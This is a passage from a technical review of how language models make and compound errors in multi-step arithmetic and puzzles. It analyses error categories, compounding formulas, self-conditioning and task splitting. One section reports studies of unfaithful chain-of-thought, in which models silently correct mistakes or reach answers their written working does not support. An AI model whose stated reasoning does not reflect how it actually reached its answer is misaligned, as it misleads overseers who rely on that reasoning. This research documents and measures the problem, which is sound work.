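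How far accuracy falls in the middle digits of an answer can help distinguish subgraph matching from compounding errors. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits without writing out the working. Accuracy was above 95% at both ends of the answer but fell to about 10% in the middle, which is no better than guessing. If a model that carries out each step gets 95% of the end digits right, its error rate per one-digit product is about 5%. With five-digit factors, an error in any of nine such products can easily spoil a middle digit, so about 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the middle digits should be right. Independent errors at a constant rate therefore can't explain these results. A model that carried out each step but made many more errors when adding the long middle columns might come closer.

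Deng and colleagues conclude that the models learned a series of shortcuts, starting with those that use the fewest digits, rather than the algorithm. A second experiment gives this some support. The researchers changed the task from a × b to a × b × 8, which adds a step to the algorithm but leaves the entropy of the answer unchanged. Gemma's accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points and Llama's fell by 3.7. However, two-digit factors allow only 8,100 problems, so the models may have answered both versions using near matches in the training data.

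The order of learning is not a reliable sign of shortcuts. The network that Bai and colleagues taught to multiply with an extra training objective also learned the outer digits first, then learned the rest.

Shortcuts for the first and last digits don't explain some errors, and neither do simple slips. When Bolton and colleagues had Qwen3.5-2B multiply without working, its answers missed the correct value by 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. That parity depends on the last two digits of both factors, so a link to one or two digits of the question can't explain the result. The model seems to have computed part of the digit correctly and lost the rest. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma.

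### The leading-digit test

The first digit of a product is more informative than the last about how a solver reached its answer, because long multiplication produces the first digit at the end, after every carry. A solver that gets this digit right without the intermediate results that long multiplication needs must have used another method to find it.

Bai and colleagues' standard network, trained only on questions and answers, comes close to such a case. It got about 81% of all digits right and learned the first digit of the product early, but it never learned the four middle ones. In the procedure, the first digit is the carry from the column to its right, which depends on the carries from the middle columns. The network probably didn't compute those carries, since it failed on the digits that come from the same columns.

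Bai and colleagues write numbers with the ones digit first, so when the network had to predict the leading digit of a product during training, the correct second digit was already in the text. That digit and the leading digits of the factors are often enough to predict the product's leading digit. For example, if two two-digit factors begin with 3 and 9 and the second digit of their product is 9, the product must begin with 2, because it can't exceed 39 × 99 = 3861.

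Getting the first digit right before the others is not suspicious in itself, because a network need not work through the columns in the order a pupil does. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in models that add and subtract. Intervening on one circuit changed the corresponding digit of the answer and left the other digits largely unchanged.

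A better test of answers given without working would use pairs of problems whose factors have the same leading digits but whose products begin with different digits, such as 31 × 96 = 2976 and 31 × 97 = 3007. A solver that uses only the factors' leading digits must give both products the same first digit, so it always gets at least one wrong. Gambardella and colleagues suspect a slightly different shortcut, rounding. A model could turn 592 × 392 into 600 × 400 = 240,000 and correctly begin its answer with 2. Rounding turns both 31 × 96 and 31 × 97 into 30 × 100 = 3000, which gives the wrong first digit for 31 × 96. A solver that carries out the full multiplication would usually get both first digits right, and its errors would not consistently favour one of the two digits. Gambardella and colleagues mention an extreme pair of this kind, two neighbouring twenty-digit numbers whose squares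 begin with 9 and 1, but they tested the models only on factors of up to five digits.

A solver that estimates to three or four significant digits would pass most of these tests, and GPT-4's first four digits in the examples above suggest that such estimates are possible. Written working allows a stricter test, because an error in the working can make the procedure and the estimate disagree. Suppose a model working on 35 × 90 writes 3 × 9 = 17 instead of 27. Adding the carried 4 gives 21, so the second partial product becomes 215 and the working leads to 2150. A model that uses its working will begin the answer with 2, while one that estimates the first digit from the question will probably still write 3, which is correct but contradicts the working. Dziri and colleagues report how often the parts of an answer were right when the models wrote scratchpads, but they do not report separately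 on answers where an earlier error should have changed the first digit.

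## Four ways a written step can be right or wrong

Dziri and colleagues also graded the steps in the models' scratchpads. They turned each written solution into a graph, compared it with the correct graph for the same problem, and sorted the nodes into four categories. This analysis is the paper's most direct evidence on whether a model uses the values it has written.

### Two checks on every step

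The first check is whether the value the model wrote for a node matches that node's value in the correct graph. For the second, the grader applies the operation the model wrote to the values the model gave for the node's parents (the nodes that feed directly into it), then checks whether the result matches the value the model wrote for the node. A step can pass one check and fail the other.

- A node is fully correct if it and every node it depends on pass both checks.
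- A node has a local error if its parents have the right values but the written operation does not yield the written value.
- A node has a propagation error if the written operation does yield the written value but at least one parent is wrong.
- A node has a restoration error if its value is right although the written operation does not yield it.

The list [3, 2, 1, 5, 2] can illustrate all of these. Its dp values should be 8, 7, 5, 5, 2 from front to back. Suppose a model correctly writes dp₅ = 2 and dp₄ = 5, but then picks the wrong number as the largest. (The scratchpads count positions from 0, so dp₃ appears there as dp[2].)

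| Line the model writes | Right value | Is the value right? | Does the line yield it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dp₃ = max(5, 1 + 2, 0) = 3 | 5 | no | no, it gives 5 | local error |
| dp₂ = max(3, 2 + 5, 0) = 7 | 7 | yes | yes | propagation error |
| dp₁ = max(7, 3 + 3, 0) = 7 | 8 | no | yes | propagation error |
| or: dp₁ = max(7, 3 + 3, 0) = 8 | 8 | yes | no, it gives 7 | restoration error |

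If the model then chooses numbers using its own dp values, it outputs [2, 1, 2, 1, 2], which selects the 2 and the 5 for a sum of 7. Correcting only dp₁ to 8 would not change this wrong answer. The model should take the first number only if dp₁ equals 3 + dp₃, and with dp₃ = 3 that sum is 6.

### Where the categories strain

The second line of the example has the right value and computes it correctly, but one parent is wrong. By definition this makes it a propagation error, even though the parent's mistake did not change the result. The maximum is 7 whether dp₃ is 3 or 5, and it would be 7 for any wrong dp₃ up to 7. The mistake reappears only at dp₁, which uses dp₃ again. Carrying can hide mistakes in the same way, because a solver that writes 5 × 9 = 46 instead of 45 still carries 4.

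The definitions depend on three facts about a step, which gives eight combinations. Taken literally, the four categories do not cover them all.

| Parents right? | Line yields the value? | Value right? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | fully correct, if everything earlier also passes |
| yes | yes | no | none |
| yes | no | yes | both local and restoration error |
| yes | no | no | local error |
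| no | yes | yes | propagation error, with a right value |
| no | yes | no | propagation error |
| no | no | yes | restoration error |
| no | no | no | none |

A step belongs in the third row only if it states the wrong operation, such as "9 + 7 = 63" where the procedure calls for 9 × 7. Dziri and colleagues write that every node falls into one of the four categories, so their code must assign the leftover cases to one of them, but the definitions do not specify which.

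The last row matters for the dispute about subgraph matching. A solver that depends on long remembered stretches of working would be expected to make further mistakes by calculating wrongly from wrong values, and no category covers that combination.

In the second row, the model carries out the wrong operation correctly. Such errors are common in arithmetic word problems, where the solver has to choose the operations. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that only 32.9% of a model's failed first attempts contained a false equation that could be located, and that every equation in the rest was true. Wrong plans carried out correctly and misread questions answered correctly together made up 47.5% of the failures in the training set. In one test problem, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the question did not require, and made no mistake after that. Wrong plans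 are less likely in long multiplication because the scratchpad prescribes the procedure.

### Error types at different depths

Dziri and colleagues graded scratchpads from GPT-4, prompted with solved examples, and from the fine-tuned GPT-3. For each layer of the computation graph, they plotted the share of nodes in each category. In every setting, nearly all nodes in the early layers were fully correct, but that share fell sharply towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. Restoration errors were common in the logic puzzle and the non-adjacent numbers task.

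A decline with depth is partly built into the definition, since a node stops being fully correct as soon as anything it depends on is wrong. One slip also produces many propagation errors. Take the solver from an earlier example who computes 7 × 49 and writes 9 × 7 = 54 instead of 63:

- The last digit and carry of 54 are 4 and 5 instead of 3 and 6.
- The next sum is 5 + 8 = 13 instead of 14.
- The last digit of 13 is 3 instead of 4, and its carry is 1, which happens to be right.
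- The final answer is 334 instead of 343.

All six of these nodes are propagation errors, and they follow from a single local error. (The leading 3 of the answer, computed as 2 + 1, has no category. It passes both checks and its parents have the right values, but something further back is wrong.)

A pupil who knew the procedure and slipped once would produce the same six-to-one ratio, so the excess of propagation errors is poor evidence that a model cannot combine steps. If anything, the 13 suggests that the model used the 5 it had written, since the usual working for 7 × 49 has 14 there. The model may still have recalled 5 + 8 = 13 from memory, so the error does not show how it added. Cases like dp₂ = 7 do not show where the operand came from, because the model would have written 7 whether or not it used the wrong parent.

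The local error rate among steps with nothing wrong before them would be more informative than the ratio of the two error types. Suppose an executor miscalculates 5% of the steps in a chain. At the tenth step, about 60% of its runs are fully correct, 3% have a local error, 35% have a propagation error, and 2% combine an earlier mistake with a new one. Dividing the 3% by the 63% that were still correct before this step recovers the 5%. If this rate stayed constant from layer to layer, the errors would look like random slips. If it rose with depth, that could mean that later steps were harder or that the model had no stored piece for them. Dziri and colleagues do not report this rate, though their plots would allow a rough estimate.

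### Right answers beside wrong working

Restoration errors, by contrast, are evidence that a model did not compute its answer from the step it wrote. If a model writes max(7, 3 + 3, 0) and then 8, the 8 did not come from that line, which equals 7. Dziri and colleagues take the many restoration errors in the puzzle and the list task as a sign of memorisation.

Dziri and colleagues also see signs of memorization in multiplication, where restoration errors were close to zero. Of the correct final answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size the models had not been trained on, 82.3% had at least one error in the working. The researchers suggest that questions and their answers may be common in the general training data while the intermediate steps are not.

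The two multiplication results are compatible because a restored final answer is one node in a large graph, and the share of restoration errors also covers the many solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The paper does not give the number of correct answers behind the 82.3% figure, but it must be at least 62, because no smaller number gives a fraction that rounds to 82.3%.

Memorization of whole answers is a doubtful explanation, however. There are 810,000 products of this size, and few texts are likely to contain 3,847 × 62 = 238,514, for example. Memorization would also be expected to produce more restoration errors in multiplication, since published text contains far more multiplications than solutions to randomly generated puzzles or lists. Yet these errors were common in the puzzles and lists and rare in multiplication. GPT-3 could have memorized similar lists during fine-tuning, but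 GPT-4 had only a few examples in its prompt.

Lucky guesses fit the difference between tasks better. Each choice in the list task has two possible outcomes, so a choice made without using the working is right about half the time. In a puzzle with three houses, an empty cell has at most three candidates. A lucky guess is much less likely for a five- or six-digit product, so chance can explain many restoration errors but not the 82.3%.

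A model may also write a wrong value and later silently correct it, computing from the question instead of from what it wrote and never mentioning the mistake. In the example, it could work out internally that dp₃ should be 5 and use that to get dp₁ = 8. It would be ignoring its own text, but it would not be recalling an answer. The small network that Bai and colleagues trained could multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, so a transformer can in principle do such work internally.

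Finally, some errors may come from the grading. Dziri and colleagues count a node as wrong if it does not appear in the correct graph, and that graph follows one algorithm. A model that split the final addition into two lines would add a correct step that the graph lacks. The puzzle graph comes from a greedy solver, which places the Ford and the Tesla in one step in the three-house puzzle. A model that placed them one at a time would write a partly filled table that is not in the graph, even though every filled cell is right.

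The template for the list scratchpads produces false comparisons such as "7 != 2 + 5", followed by the right choice. A strict parser would classify the calculation as wrong and the value as right, even if the model had copied the format perfectly. The paper does not explain how the grading handles such lines.

It is hard to choose between these explanations for the 82.3% without knowing how many of the errors are artefacts. Asking the model for the same products without working would help. If it still got them right, the answers probably came from memory or internal calculation. If it got most of them wrong, the working must have helped despite its errors.

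### Later studies of written steps

Later grading schemes have kept the distinction between new and inherited mistakes. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a separate class for steps that build on wrong intermediate results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which deals with puzzles, distinguishes between wrong deductions made from correct premises and "cascading" errors, where an earlier wrong conclusion becomes a premise.

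*Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles* (Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues, 2024) is the closest follow-up on logic grids. The researchers gave 274 puzzles to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and graded each sentence of the solutions by whether its premise and its conclusion were right. GPT-4o did most of the grading and agreed with the researchers on about 86% of the steps in a sample of 20 solutions. GPT-4 was the most accurate model but solved only 14 puzzles (5.1%), even though more than 46% of its sentences drew a right conclusion from a right premise. Correct deductions came mainly in the first half of a solution and errors in the second.

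The most common errors in this study were wrong conclusions from right premises, the counterpart of local errors. This differs from the 2023 result, perhaps because the models wrote freely and often went back to the clues. In the scratchpads of Dziri and colleagues, each table builds on the last, so one mistake affects every later step. Tyagi and colleagues also found right conclusions from wrong premises, but they did not grade separately whether the conclusion followed from the premise. This group therefore mixes restoration errors with hidden mistakes like the one at dp₂.

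Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for restoration errors, which are mistakes that a model silently corrects later. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to search for these errors in the responses of five models from 2024 to three sets of maths and science questions. Depending on the model and the question set, they found them in 0% to 2.14% of correct responses. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 82.3% from Dziri and colleagues, who counted any error in the working and tested GPT-3 on problems larger than those in its fine-tuning data.

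Arcuschin and colleagues think the restoration errors they found are probably due to contamination, meaning that the questions were in the training data. Not all of their examples fit that explanation. In one, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number in the basket y, wrote y = 2 × y, and two steps later wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, which led to the right answer. The 140 follows directly from the question, so this looks like a slip in notation that the model did not repeat. In another, the grader objected to a remark about a safe distance from a dragon, but the calculation did not use that remark. As evidence of contamination, they show that newer models could recall details of old competition problems, but they did not test whether the models had memorised the questions that produced restoration errors.

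A right answer after a wrong step is less puzzling if the model detects the mistake. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) therefore separates recoveries in which the model explicitly identifies its error from those in which it does not. The 2023 scratchpads had no lines for corrections, but reasoning models write long drafts before they answer and often correct their mistakes explicitly.

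*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 1,260 solutions into graphs and to judge the steps in the maths and science problems. The three reasoning models in the study checked a recent step about 19 times per solution. Where they explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Of the wrong steps in their solutions, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a right one. Only this last group resembles restoration errors or hidden mistakes. For such models, a figure like the 82.3%, which counts right answers with an error anywhere in the working, would include many errors the model had already discarded.

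Even recent models sometimes reach the right answer through a false step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. The researchers marked the first false step whether or not the answer depended on it, so some of these errors may have been harmless. Finding that step was also difficult. When the physicists and a separate review by language models both identified a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. Unlike multiplication, a physics derivation usually has no known correct value for every step.

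Models may rarely catch the errors that do affect their answers. *ARBOR* (2026) traced which steps the final answer depended on in long solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Most wrong answers, but few right ones, depended on deductions that did not follow from what the model had established so far. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of such deductions on every task.

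## How errors compound over many steps

An error that a model does not catch stays in the text, where later steps can use it. Dziri and colleagues derive two upper limits on how often a model can still reach the right answer as problems grow, one for steps that don't depend on each other and one for chains, in which each step uses the previous step's result. Both limits depend on the per-step error rate ε, the probability that the model computes a step wrongly when everything before it is right.

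### Independent steps

Multiplying an m-digit number by an n-digit number means computing n partial products, one for each digit of the second number, and then adding them. No partial product depends on another. Dziri and colleagues assume that the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, that these errors are independent, and that the addition is always right. The probability that all n partial products are right is then (1 − ε)ⁿ.

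Wrong partial products can still add up to the right answer. For 12 × 34, they should be 48 and 360, but a model that wrote 58 and 350 would also get 408. Let c be an upper limit on the probability of such a coincidence, called a collision, when at least one partial product is wrong. The model can succeed by getting every partial product right or through a collision, so

P(success) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ + c × (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) = c + (1 − ε)ⁿ(1 − c).

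As n grows, (1 − ε)ⁿ shrinks towards 0 and the limit falls to c. In long multiplication, collisions are rare. A single wrong partial product always changes the sum, so at least two must be wrong and their errors must cancel exactly. Dziri and colleagues put the collision probability below 10ᵐ × 0.1ⁿ, which also shrinks towards 0 as the second factor gets longer. (For two factors of the same length, this expression equals 1 and rules nothing out, but the true probability must be far lower.)

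The formulas and proofs in *Faith and Fate* show that the failure probability rises with n as the limit on success decreases. The main text incorrectly describes the failure probability as "decreasing" exponentially with n, both here and in the result for chains.

From the formula, Dziri and colleagues conclude that a model that adds perfectly but gets some partial products wrong will almost always fail once the second factor is long enough. This conclusion depends on the assumption that errors are independent. A pupil might, for example, follow the procedure perfectly but believe that 7 × 8 is 54. When she multiplies a two-digit number that contains neither a 7 nor an 8, she never needs the false fact, so she gets the right answer however long the other number is. This is true of 56 of the 90 two-digit numbers, so as the other number gets longer, her success rate levels off at 62% instead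 of falling to 0. Her errors are not independent, because every partial product in a problem uses the same two-digit number. Random slips produce the exponential decline, whereas a solver that consistently gets a few steps wrong will fail some problems every time and others never.

### Chains of steps

A model that computes dp₁ from dp₂ and dp₃, or carries a digit into the next column, applies the same operation again to its own output. Let sₙ be the probability that the result is right after n such steps. There are two ways for it to be right:

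- The previous result was right and the model made no error. The probability of this is (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁.
- The previous result was wrong, but the model returned to the right one. The probability of this is at most c(1 − sₙ₋₁), where c now stands for the recovery probability, the chance that a run which has gone wrong returns to a correct state at the next step.

Adding the two gives

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁) = (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c.

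Over many steps, this limit settles at the value that the formula leaves unchanged. Solving s = (1 − ε − c)s + c gives s = c/(c + ε). Each step multiplies the remaining distance to that value by 1 − ε − c. For a run that starts from a correct state, this means

sₙ ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)ⁿ × ε/(c + ε).

The table shows the limit for an error rate of 1%.

| Recovery probability | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | In the long run |
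|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 39.2% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 56.6% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Failure on long chains is therefore nearly certain only if the recovery probability is much smaller than the error rate. Dziri and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable because, if errors spread about evenly over all possible results, the chance of landing on the right one by mistake is roughly ε divided by the number of possible results.

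That argument covers only lucky recoveries. A model that rereads and corrects its work could have a recovery probability, c, well above its error rate, ε, and the formula would then allow high accuracy at any length. A very low c was a fair assumption for the scratchpads of 2023, but it is a much weaker one for reasoning models. Dziri and colleagues also extend the result to tasks with several valid solutions by considering only whether the current state is valid. The same value, c/(c + ε), appears in that result, and the proof does not establish that c is small.

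### How large the error rate is

Neither limit determines ε, and how quickly exponential decay lowers accuracy in practice depends almost entirely on ε. Multiplying two five-digit numbers involves only five partial products. If errors in these were independent and the addition were always right, a model that solved 1% of such problems would be getting each partial product right only about 40% of the time, since 0.4⁵ is about 0.01. With an error rate of 1% per partial product, it would solve about 95% of them. Compounding therefore doesn't fully explain the collapse in the 2023 experiments, because it doesn't explain why the error rate per step was so high.

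In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues use the same formula to ask how long a task a model can complete. If it gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, it completes H steps with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives the horizon:

H = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
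|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate. To complete 128 steps instead of 64 with a 50% chance of success, a model must improve its accuracy per step from 98.9% to 99.5%. Reaching 256 steps takes only another 0.3 percentage points. A test of single steps would therefore show progress slowing down while the length of the tasks that the model could complete kept doubling. Dziri and colleagues use this formula to argue for a limit on transformers, but it also implies that small improvements in accuracy are valuable.

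The smooth exponential curve behind both arguments holds only if the error rate is constant, errors are independent, recovery from errors is rare, and every step of the task matters. Later experiments have tested each of these conditions.

### Error rates that rise along the way

Sinha and colleagues tested execution on its own by giving models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. The prompt supplied both the numbers and the order in which to add them, and the models had to keep a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, these two words bring the total to 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total falls to −39.

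In the first experiment, the models received one word per turn and had to answer with the new total, without any working. All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn, except the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result. The larger models in each family went more turns before making a mistake, although the smaller ones could already do a single step.

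Sinha and colleagues tested models on each operation separately, and the models stayed almost perfect over long sequences both at looking up a word and at adding two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when the models had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

The researchers also measured how often the model changed the total by the right amount. Correctly adding 20 to a wrong total counts as correct on this measure, so an early mistake does not automatically count against later turns. This accuracy still fell as the conversation went on. Two plausible causes were the growing length of the text and the model's own errors in it.

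To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the first turn, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of inserted errors rose. They call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors once its context contains its own earlier errors. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still did worse after a flawed one. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a model that sees many wrong totals is more likely to produce another.

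Qwen3 models that think before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right result instead of the most likely continuation, or removing the thinking from earlier turns may help. The models' thinking also did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have added up all the words again each time and avoided the effect partly because they did not use their written results.

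Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models without thinking. This works here because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new word, but it would not suit a task that needs older results. Asking the models to check their previous total helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the checks used up the available context, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

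Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake in a long task, because the context contains no errors until then. The probability of a perfect run is the product of each step's probability of being right given that all the earlier steps were right, so it doesn't depend on how the model responds to planted errors. Qwen3-32B's short run of error-free turns must therefore have another cause, such as the length of the text or the difficulty of keeping track of the total while looking up a word.

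Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake. It makes recovery less likely and produces more local errors in the rest of the run. Anyone who estimates ε from all the steps in a solution, including those after the first error, will overestimate it. A model can also look as if it had lost the procedure when it is reacting to one early slip. (In a long draft that the model later corrects, an error could still raise the risk of further errors before a right answer. The planted errors were in earlier answers, so the experiment did not test this.)

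A further experiment measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without working, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. With thinking, the results for models of 2025 were very different:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
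| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column follows from the horizon formula and assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that the models took one step per word. But a solver can add groups of numbers separately and then combine the totals, so 2,176 words need not mean 2,176 dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices (tables of numbers), which researchers generally believe a network can't compute in a fixed number of layers. No model could multiply even two matrices without working, but all the models did substantially better with thinking.

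Even with these reservations, GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors always overwhelm a transformer after a few dozen steps. The result provides little evidence about whether the model could choose the steps itself, because the prompt specified them.

### A decline steeper than exponential

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the shape of the decline on tasks that repeat one simple operation. In the simplest, the model replaces each letter in a string with the next one in a short alphabet, so with the letters A to D, ADBAA becomes BACBB. Each letter can be replaced without looking at the others. The other tasks were adding two long numbers and multiplying strings of the symbols I, X, Y and Z position by position, while keeping track of an overall factor. (These symbols stand for operators in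 quantum mechanics and have a small multiplication table of their own.)

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, without access to tools. For most lengths, each model got 100 problems, ten to a prompt. In all 19 combinations of model and task where Hou and colleagues measured a curve, accuracy stayed close to perfect for short strings and then dropped quickly, more steeply than a constant error rate would produce. The length at which half the answers were wrong ranged from 7 to 344.

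They describe the decline with the formula

P(success) = exp(−β₀ × N × αᴺ⁻¹),

where N is the length, β₀ is the error rate on a very short problem and α measures how fast that rate grows with length. If α is 1, the formula gives the usual exponential decline. The fitted values lay between 1.003 and 1.10, which looks like a small difference but has a large effect over many steps. The table shows an example with β₀ = 0.001.

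| Length | Success if α = 1 | Success if α = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 88% |
| 100 | 90% | 49% |
| 150 | 86% | 6% |

The formula is not well established. Hou and colleagues also fitted three other curves that bend downwards similarly, and one of these, a stretched exponential, fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases. The data rule out a constant error rate but do not show which curve is right.

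Hou and colleagues infer from the steep drop that errors at different positions influence each other, but independent errors would produce the same kind of curve if they became more likely further into a string, or in longer strings generally. Clustered errors would make perfect runs more common than scattered errors at the same average rate, because some runs would contain many errors and others none. The simplest explanation is that each step is harder for models in a longer problem, perhaps because they lose track of their position. Hou and colleagues also built a model from statistical physics in which the positions affect each other at random. It reproduces the drop only because they assume that these effects do not weaken as the string gets longer, and they present it as a description, not an explanation of what happens inside the network.

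A steep drop in accuracy as problems get longer is not enough to show that a model is matching stored pieces. GPT-4's accuracy on multiplication fell faster than a constant error rate predicts, which could suggest that the model lacked a general procedure. But newer models show the same kind of drop when they replace letters in a string, a task with a single rule that they follow almost perfectly on short strings.

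### Whether every step counts

The exponential argument is often applied to tokens instead of steps, with every token equally likely to be wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attribute this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun as well as to Dziri and colleagues. They object that most tokens are easy. In their view, only about 5% to 10% depend on distant parts of the text, and grammar and the nearby words nearly determine the rest. They call the first group key tokens and propose

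P(success) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where n is the number of tokens, k the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non the error rates for key tokens and for all others. If 50 tokens in a text of 1,000 are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others are always right, the text is right 61% of the time. At a uniform error rate of 1%, that figure would be 0.004%.

How success declines depends on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with the length of the text, n. If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, the decline is still exponential but slower, and success falls to 50% at about 766 tokens instead of 69. For the decline to be slower than exponential, k must grow more slowly than n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, and if k stops growing, success can level off. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k does grow slowly, but they ran no experiments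 of their own and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one task.

Majority voting, in which a model solves a problem several times and the most common answer wins, can work very well when errors compound uniformly. They argue that it could not, and cite its success as further evidence against uniform compounding. But if each attempt has a 37% chance of being right and nearly all wrong attempts end in different answers, about seven out of 20 attempts will agree on the right answer and hardly any of the others will agree with each other. The gains from voting are evidence that wrong answers differ from one another, as they would if the slips were independent.

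The objection also only partly applies to *Faith and Fate*, where n counts applications of an operation, not tokens. The wording of a scratchpad may be easy to get right, but the number of one-digit products still grows with the length of both factors. In a later paper, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) reread several studies that found a steep decline in accuracy, including the one by Dziri and colleagues. They conclude that accuracy fell mainly with features of the task, such as the size of the computation graph, and not with the length of the text itself. They grant that reliability remains hard to achieve where the number of hard decisions grows with the task. Long multiplication is such a case, so it helps little there if only a handful of tokens matter in other text.

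A wrong value in a computation graph doesn't always make the answer wrong. For the list [3, 2, 1, 5, 2], the right value of dp₂ is 7. If a model writes 6 instead, dp₁ is still max(6, 3 + 5, 0) = 8. The model then takes the 3, which rules out the 2 next to it whatever dp₂ is, and the final output is right. Dziri and colleagues apply their result for chains to the whole set of dp values, so this run still counts as a failure in the proof. On this task, the formula therefore limits the chance that every dp value is right, not the chance that the answer is right.

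Carrying shows a different problem with the idea of a chain, because a wrong carry usually doesn't make the next one wrong. In 235 × 9, a solver multiplies 5 by 9 and should carry 4. If she carries 5, she gets 3 × 9 + 5 = 32 instead of 31 and writes the wrong digit, but she still carries 3, so the remaining digits are right. Her answer is 2125 instead of 2115. A carry that is wrong by one changes the next carry only about one time in ten, but the wrong digit stays in the answer. Long products are fragile mostly because every digit has to be right, and much less because one error causes others.

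Dziri and colleagues add that errors can grow without limit when a model applies an operation repeatedly. This happens if each step enlarges the deviation it receives, or passes it on in full while adding new errors. Carrying tends to shrink a deviation because only the tens move to the next step, and taking the maximum in the dp calculation never enlarges it. The size of the deviation hardly matters for tasks with one exact answer.

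### Splitting the task, voting and looking ahead

If every step had the same probability p of success, splitting a long task of N steps into parts would not help. Two halves would each succeed with probability pᴺᐟ², so both would succeed with probability pᴺ, the same as the whole task. Any gain from splitting therefore means that steps are easier in a short task than in a long one.

Hou and colleagues found such a gain for the strings of I, X, Y and Z. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 50% at a length of about 80 when it worked on each string whole, at 136 when it used two parts, and at 155 when it used three. It almost never made a mistake when recombining the parts. With three parts, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash split only 76% of the problems correctly, and even when all the parts were right, it combined them correctly only 76% of the time. On the full task, which includes the overall factor,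 these errors cancelled much of the benefit of splitting.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on two puzzles, with solutions split as finely as one move per call. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves n disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of n pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt explained the best strategy. The models either wrote out the whole solution, restarted from time to time with only the current position, or made each move in a separate call that showed only the current position.

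Separate calls generally worked best, which again suggests that a long text makes each step harder. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger puzzles, where it did better when it could write several moves at a time and choose where to stop. A serious disadvantage of separate calls is that a model given only the current position can't detect an earlier wrong move and so can't go back. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. In the formula for chains, this design makes c close to 0.

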